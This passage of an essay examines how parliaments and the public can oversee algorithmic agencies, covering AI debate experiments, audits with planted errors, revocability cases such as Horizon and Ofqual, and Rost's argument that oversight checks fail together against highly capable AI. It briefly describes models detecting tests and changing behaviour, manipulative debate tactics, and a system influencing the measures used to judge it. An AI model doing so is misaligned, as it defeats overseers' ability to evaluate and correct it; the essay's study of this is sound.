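and if this equals 1, the second opinion adds nothing. Suppose the benefits agency buys a second model to check the 16,900 claims that the first one flags at threshold B, of which 12,000 are wrong and 4,900 sound:

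| Second model | Wrong claims it also flags | Sound claims it also flags | Weight | Wrong claims as a share of those both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 7,200 | about 25 | 120 | 99.7% |
| Shares many of the first model's mistakes | 10,800 | 2,940 | 1.5 | 79% |
| Usually repeats the first model | 10,800 | 4,410 | 1 | 71% |

The model that usually repeats the first model agrees with it on 90 per cent of these claims, while the independent model agrees with it on only 43 per cent. A minister who was reassured by high agreement would therefore prefer the model that adds no information. Companies often train their models on much the same text by similar methods, so agreement between their models is probably weak evidence unless someone has tested whether they make the same mistakes.

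Ratings by other experts include a doctor's licence, which shows that qualified people found the doctor competent. A model might have test scores and a certificate, but these cover only one version of the model on one set of cases. An update can make the certificate out of date overnight, whereas a doctor's medical opinions rarely change that suddenly.

A novice needs no technical knowledge to ask who paid for a favourable report. Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies did. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, such as companies choosing to study their best drugs. But a parliament has good reason to ask for a second evaluation of a model if the first came from the firm that sells it,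 or from an agency that has already announced the savings. Outsiders will find it much harder to spot a bias that a whole field shares.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, people there can check the prediction that day by looking up. Car owners who can't diagnose a fault can still tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. People come to trust navigation software and weather forecasts in the same way.

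Many public decisions never reach a point where the outcome shows whether they were right. If a model approves a wrong claim, the money goes out and normally nobody finds out. If it rates a child as low risk and officials leave the child at home, they may learn of a disaster, but if they remove the child, they will never know whether anything would have happened. Random audits can supply part of a track record, but only for questions investigators can answer, and a good record on routine claims may not carry over to unusual ones.

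Goldman's conclusion is mixed, since novices often lack access to the evidence they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes abandoning the problem as Goldman framed it. Public institutions can do more than an isolated novice because they can order tests and demand disclosure.

### Judging between two AI arguments

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed that people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge would only have to follow the argument.

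In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later reported that AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Stronger judges reached 75.6 per cent accuracy after a debate, compared with 92.5 per cent for an expert judge. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when a lone adviser was, because greater persuasiveness helped advisers more when they were arguing for a wrong answer.

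In the 2024 experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, note that later work without this advantage did not find debate consistently better than letting judges answer alone. Their own experiments gave the debaters no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, in three short turns each. Human judges without expertise in these subjects chose between two statements before and after reading the exchange. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start from a mistaken general belief about the topic.

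After reading a debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. After a conversation with a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Debate made people more accurate, but individuals who had read one were still wrong more than four times in ten, compared with half the time for guessing.

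The results for AI judges were mixed. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. When identical judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed when Carro and colleagues used different models as judges, which fits Goldman's point about independence.

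Debate seems to work better where answers are easy to verify. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker judges in such areas. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support for the idea that truth has an advantage, but it also found that models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for positions they did not hold.

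The style of an argument can sway the people judging it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as jargon, padding, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on what the reader had heard first. These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The results were too uncertain to establish an effect for any single technique. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. But a system trained to win debates could learn what sways its judges.

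A debate could still help the official who has 11 minutes for each stopped claim. One model would argue for payment and another against it, and each could point to the pages of the file that the official most needs to read. But if the agency used copies of the same model on both sides, both might miss the same fault. These experiments also all used questions with a right answer. The choice of threshold B has no right answer of that kind, so no debate record could show that it is correct.

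### A proof that nobody has to read

Computer-checked mathematics offers much firmer grounds for trust. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

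There are two reasons people can verify Claude's proof without understanding it, trusting Claude, or knowing how Claude came up with it. First, the statement being proved is exact. It is that certain zeros of one function all lie on a single line, and mathematicians can read the short Lean version to confirm that it means this. Second, the checker is trustworthy. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, it is far smaller than the proofs it checks, and people who doubt it can write their own and compare the results.

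Few public decisions have both properties. A benefit calculation is exact once the facts and rules are fixed, so a checker could confirm that software had applied the rules correctly. The same checker would also have approved Robodebt's sums, because the system averaged people's incomes exactly as its designers intended. Houston's teacher scores also came from an exact formula, but the teachers had no checker they could use. People may trust a court to apply the US ban on "unfair" business practices, but nobody can write down exactly what the ban forbids. Counting paper ballots comes closest to having both properties, since the question is exact and rival parties can watch the same count.

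Exact checks could still reduce how much people have to take on trust. Parliament might require a proof that the agency's software can never stop a payment without sending the claimant a notice. Such a proof would guarantee that the program sends the notice, but not that the address is current. A proof that the program never reads a claimant's postcode would also be possible, but it would not show that the program treats neighbourhoods fairly, because other data can reveal where someone lives.

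### Citizens' panels

For questions that no program can check, people might rely on a citizens' panel, a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear experts, discuss an issue and make a recommendation. Supporters argue that people without the time to study the issue can reasonably follow the panel's advice. Lafont disagrees, arguing that unless the panel is unanimous, people outside it have no more reason to think that its majority shares their values than that its minority does. Panel members also often change their minds during the discussions, so they may no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble. They represent only themselves and are not accountable to anyone outside the panel. Lafont considers this a small problem when panels advise but a serious one when they make binding decisions.

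Goodin's example of a panel held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic suggests how people can use panels without deferring to them blindly. Many members arrived opposed to having two-thirds of Parliament choose the president, because they saw this as leaving the choice to politicians. They came to prefer it to a direct election, because only the big parties could run a national campaign, while Parliament would have to agree on someone acceptable to both sides. People who watched on television could adopt the panel's argument as well as its conclusion. Lafont welcomes panels that give the public reasons in this way, or that citizens can convene themselves to put a proposal before parliament.

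Her objection also seems weaker if a panel publishes how different kinds of members voted. She discusses survey research in which people cared whether a panel included enough members like them in ways relevant to the issue. If 40 in every 1,000 adults claim benefits, a random panel of 100 will have four claimants on average, and about one panel in 60 will have none. A panel considering the agency's threshold could deliberately include twenty claimants. If seventeen of them favoured threshold B after hearing the evidence, a claimant outside the panel would have some reason to expect to agree with them.

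A panel of this kind is well suited to deciding how many sound claims the agency may hold up for each wrong one it catches, because that is a question about aims. It can't find out on its own whether the model holds up 4,900 sound claims or 29,400, so it needs those figures from someone it can trust.

### Independent auditors

An auditor with technical skill and full access could supply those figures, but parliament must then decide whether to believe the auditor. Goldman's evidence is more useful for judging the auditor than it was for judging the model. Parliament can find out who pays the auditor, and can have an audit office choose and pay one so that the agency has nothing to offer in return for a favourable report. It can hire a second auditor who draws a separate sample and uses different methods, which makes agreement between the two informative. It can also establish a track record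 for auditors.

Suppose the audit office secretly puts one known error in each of 20 claim files and mixes these with the files an auditor is due to examine. A careful auditor has a 90 per cent chance of finding each error, and a careless one has a 50 per cent chance. If auditors must find at least 16 errors to pass, about 96 per cent of careful auditors will pass and about 0.6 per cent of careless ones will. Members of parliament could understand the result without understanding anything about the model.

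Trusting an auditor who passes a test with planted errors is not reflectively blind, and it need not be politically blind if elected representatives, perhaps advised by a panel, decide what the auditor must look for. An auditor told only to measure fraud would not report that people with irregular hours were losing their income seven times as often as necessary. Planted errors have a similar limit, because the audit office can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. To find other kinds, it would have to let people with different suspicions, such as a claimants' charity and its own statisticians, run their own tests on the model.

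## Whether one criterion can replace another

A good auditor makes an agency more answerable. If an agency were answerable enough, it might not matter that claimants could not appeal or that nobody elected had approved it. One way to test this is to imagine institutions that meet three of the four criteria and fail the other.

### Four institutions, each with one criterion missing

In 1931 an unelected colonial governor founded a harbour office by decree on an island that is now a democracy, and the decree is still in force. The office licenses boats and runs the lifeboats. Its director answers to a parliamentary committee, skippers can appeal against its decisions, and it changes its rules when islanders change their minds. Nearly everyone likes it, but no elected person decided that it should exist or how far its powers should extend.

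This hardly matters until the office starts to set fishing quotas, which the decree neither allows nor forbids. The committee can ask the director why, and a court can work out what the governor probably meant. Neither can find out what powers the islanders' representatives wanted the office to have, because the representatives never decided. If parliament can amend the decree, it can settle the question quickly, and its choice to leave the decree alone for so long implies some democratic approval. If the constitution protects the decree from amendment, the islanders still get an excellent service, but the late governor's decree determines its powers. The other criteria then improve how the office uses those powers without giving anyone elected a say in what they are.

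Now take a water board that voters elect every two years. It keeps within its statute and follows public opinion on prices, but it never gives reasons for anything. Householders can take a disputed bill to a tribunal, which reads the meter and works out the bill afresh. (Without a tribunal that starts afresh, the lack of reasons would defeat contestability too.)

Elections and appeals can stand in for answerability where results are quick and visible, but they do little elsewhere. Suppose a water board's customers have half as many supply interruptions one year. The cause may be new pumps or a wet summer, and the board won't say which. Voters can still dismiss the board for results they notice within two years. But they have almost no control over how it looks after pipes that will burst in fifteen years, because nobody can make it reveal whether it inspects them.

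A school transport agency has the opposite problem. Parliament created it, the public supports its policy, and its director explains the results every year to a committee with an excellent auditor. It decides 50,000 applications a year and gets 99 per cent of them right, but the 500 families it gets wrong have nobody to appeal to. One of these families has a five-kilometre walk to school, but the distance is 900 metres on the agency's map, which still shows a footbridge that the council demolished in the spring.

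The committee is right to praise the agency, and no government will lose power over 500 bus passes, but neither fact helps this child get to school. The committee could take up the family's complaint as a favour. If it had to hear every such complaint and could change the decision, it would be an appeals body, and the agency would then meet the criterion of contestability. Appeals would also help the agency, because the parents knew about the footbridge long before an auditor could have found out.

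In the last case, a 1974 law closes shops on Sundays and lets a licensing board make exceptions for pharmacies. The board publishes its reasons, reports to parliament and has a fair appeals panel. For twenty years, about 70 per cent of people have wanted the shops to open on Sundays. Shopkeepers who appeal lose, and they should, because the law is clear. Most members of parliament think the law is out of date, but no party wants to spend a week debating it. Everyone involved has followed the rules, but the public still does not have the change it wants. Better procedure at the board would not help, because the board cannot change the law.

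But some institutions, such as central banks, ought to move slowly. And if opinion about Sunday shopping had not changed since 1974, the unchanging policy would have done the public no harm. A gap between policy and opinion is therefore weak evidence of a failure if it lasts a year or two, but strong evidence if it lasts twenty years.

### The power to take a decision back

The harbour office and the licensing board would both be less troubling if parliament readily changed the laws behind them. This suggests a fifth criterion, revocability, the practical ability to take back a delegated decision and still get it made. Authorization covers only the legal side of this, since whoever grants a power can usually withdraw it. Taking a decision back in practice also requires staff with the right skills, the data they need, and another workable way to make the decision.

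England had all of these in 2020. The government cancelled school exams that March because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to base grades on teachers' assessments but adjust them statistically to keep results roughly in line with earlier years. According to Ofqual (2020), 89 per cent of respondents to its consultation agreed with the aims of the adjustment. Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades* reports that the adjustment had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades.

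Four days later Ofqual's chair gave way. *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (Taylor, 2020) announced that students would get the teachers' grade or the adjusted one, whichever was higher. Ofqual could move this fast because the exam boards already had the teachers' grades, which the algorithm had used as an input. Official guidance, *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), told A-level students to ask their schools for the new results.

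The reversal disrupted university admissions and brought back the problem the adjustment was meant to solve, that some teachers grade more generously than others. A fallback can be worth having even if it is worse in some ways than the system it replaces.

The Post Office has had much more trouble leaving Horizon, the accounting system behind the wrongful prosecutions of subpostmasters. Its contract with Fujitsu was due to expire in March 2023. In *IT services* (2021), a procurement notice, the Post Office planned to move Horizon out of Fujitsu's data centres by then and bought up to two more years of support. It gave up on that move, at a cost of £95m according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. Its own replacement system fell so far behind that by October 2023, according to a later Post Office notice, nothing could be ready before the next expiry date in March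 2025. The Post Office has since abandoned that replacement because of its cost.

In November 2025 the Post Office extended its Horizon agreement with Fujitsu by another year, to March 2027, for £41 million. *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. Horizon combines five systems and uses outdated versions of programming languages. A new contractor might not acquire all of Fujitsu's know-how, and moving the data would be difficult. No product on the market met all the Post Office's needs without much further development.

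The Post Office always had the legal power to leave Horizon, because the contract would have expired if the company had not kept extending it. A spokeswoman said that the company wanted to be off Horizon "as soon as possible", according to The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software*. In 2026 it hired Accenture to take over running Horizon and signed a £141 million contract with OneView Commerce for new tills. The detailed plans and dates were still unsettled when the supplier announced that contract in August (OneView Commerce, 2026), more than six years after the High Court had ruled against Horizon.

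The Pentagon moved away from a system much faster. In March 2026 the US Defense Secretary gave the department six months to stop using Claude, because Anthropic would not drop limits on using the model for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and other military software depended on it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that staff were delaying the change and that some had gone back to searching data in Excel. One contractor thought that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Yet *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake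 to have relied on a single model.

Rival models made this exit possible, but most of the work moved from one AI system to another. An agency that wanted people to make the decisions again would need staff who still knew how to make them, and a second AI supplier can't provide those staff.

How hard it is to take a decision back also depends on what the system does. Suppose the minister switches off the benefits agency's model at threshold B and pays every claim until something better is ready. The agency would then pay the 12,000 wrong claims that the model catches each year. At £1,000 each, these would cost £1 million a month, if false claims did not increase once people heard about the change. A minister could afford this for a while. But if the minister switched off the software that sends out the payments, a million claimants would get nothing.

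Revocability is a separate criterion because it can fail even when the other criteria are mostly met. By 2025 an inquiry had questioned the Post Office's executives for years, subpostmasters had beaten it in court, and the company itself wanted what the public wanted, yet its branches still ran on the Horizon computer system. But revocability cannot replace the other criteria. A parliament that could end any system overnight but knew nothing about how well each one worked would have no more control than a thermostat that switches at random. Taking back a delegated decision also should not always be quick, because some delegations exist to make a promise believable.

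### Whether the criteria fail together

If each criterion guards against something different, an institution that is weak on one may still be safe because of the others. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that this safety depends on governors and governed having comparable minds, which theories of government assume but rarely state. On this assumption, citizens can follow the reasons they hear, judge whether an interference is arbitrary, and tell whether an authority has a good record.

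Rost uses a central bank as an example of checks that work independently, so that the others still work when one is weak. The bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but its governor still has to testify before legislators, who have economists to help them, and politicians can appoint someone else. Rost then imagines an artificial system far more capable than any human institution, which governs one limited area under a constitution. Humans may overrule it, must renew its mandate regularly, and can assume that it is at least trying to do its job. Its overseers cannot follow its reasons, so publishing them achieves little. They also cannot judge its answers to their questions or tell when to punish it. All three checks depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system, so they fail together.

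The argument is right about the parts of each criterion that require evaluation. But most criteria also have parts that work on observed results, or on a bare power to refuse:

| Criterion | Requires evaluating decisions | Requires only results or a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Noticing which technical choices are really policy | Setting a numerical limit, or repealing the law |
| Answerability | Judging the reasons an agency gives | Comparing its results with a target |
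| Contestability | Deciding a hard case on its merits | Correcting a fact that the claimant can prove |
| Responsiveness | Foreseeing what a policy will do | Reacting to effects that people can see |
| Revocability | Judging whether the alternative would decide better | Switching to the alternative |

The students of 2020 relied almost entirely on the right-hand column. They did not need to understand the algorithm, because each could compare the grade it produced with the one their teachers had given. The public rejected the system because of the grades it gave. Ofqual itself judged that the system had been working as intended, and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable.

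Results can mislead, however. The students saw their own lowered grades, but not the advantage that generous grading would give them over the following year's applicants. Rost also replies that a sufficiently capable system could anticipate and influence the measures by which people judge it, and might affect so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. The power to refuse can fail too, since a formal right to overrule the system is worth little if people cannot manage without it. The Post Office is in roughly that position, even though its system is not intelligent.

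Rost therefore suggests giving such a system only tasks whose outcomes people can assess, and having several systems check one another. These checks would work only if the systems made different mistakes.

### How large the gap is now

Rost writes about superintelligence, but public agencies in 2026 mostly use far simpler systems. A companion paper by Rost rates six existing arrangements for governing AI. One concerns COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, which did hardly better than untrained volunteers. Another is the US Food and Drug Administration's system for approving medical devices that use AI. The agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, and its reviewers could still assess how most of them performed. Rost rates its accountability as strong. An overseer who can't evaluate a benefits model today usually lacks access, time or a statistician,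 and a government can supply all three.

The definition of a large gap adds to the doubt. Rost calls a gap "radical" when it is wide enough to break the checks that work for existing institutions, so a radical gap breaks them by definition. The open question is whether any real system has reached that point. Rost also answers a related charge, that standards taken from democratic theory are bound to condemn a superhuman governor, by noting that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This is a fair defence of the standards, but it doesn't show how wide a gap must be to break the checks.

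The most capable current models are a harder case than COMPAS, because some can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. In the companion paper, Rost finds more strain where overseers have to follow a system's reasoning than where they can step in from outside, which fits the theory. But the most capable systems in the sample are also subject to some of the weakest rules, including AI companies' voluntary promises. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether the ability gap or the weak rules cause the strain. The ratings are also one person's judgment.

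Checks can fail together even when there is no gap in ability. Suppose a parliamentary committee, a tribunal and a newspaper each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault in the benefits model. If they investigate separately, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the agency's own report, and the report leaves out such a fault 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it 25 times as often.

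Ministers and MPs made this mistake over Horizon, as the Ombudsman did over Robodebt, though people could have understood either system. Rost probably overstates how far present systems exceed their overseers' understanding, but is right that several checks can depend on the same thing. For now, the shared weakness is more often reliance on a single source of information than a limit of human understanding, and a parliament can reduce that reliance by funding a second source.
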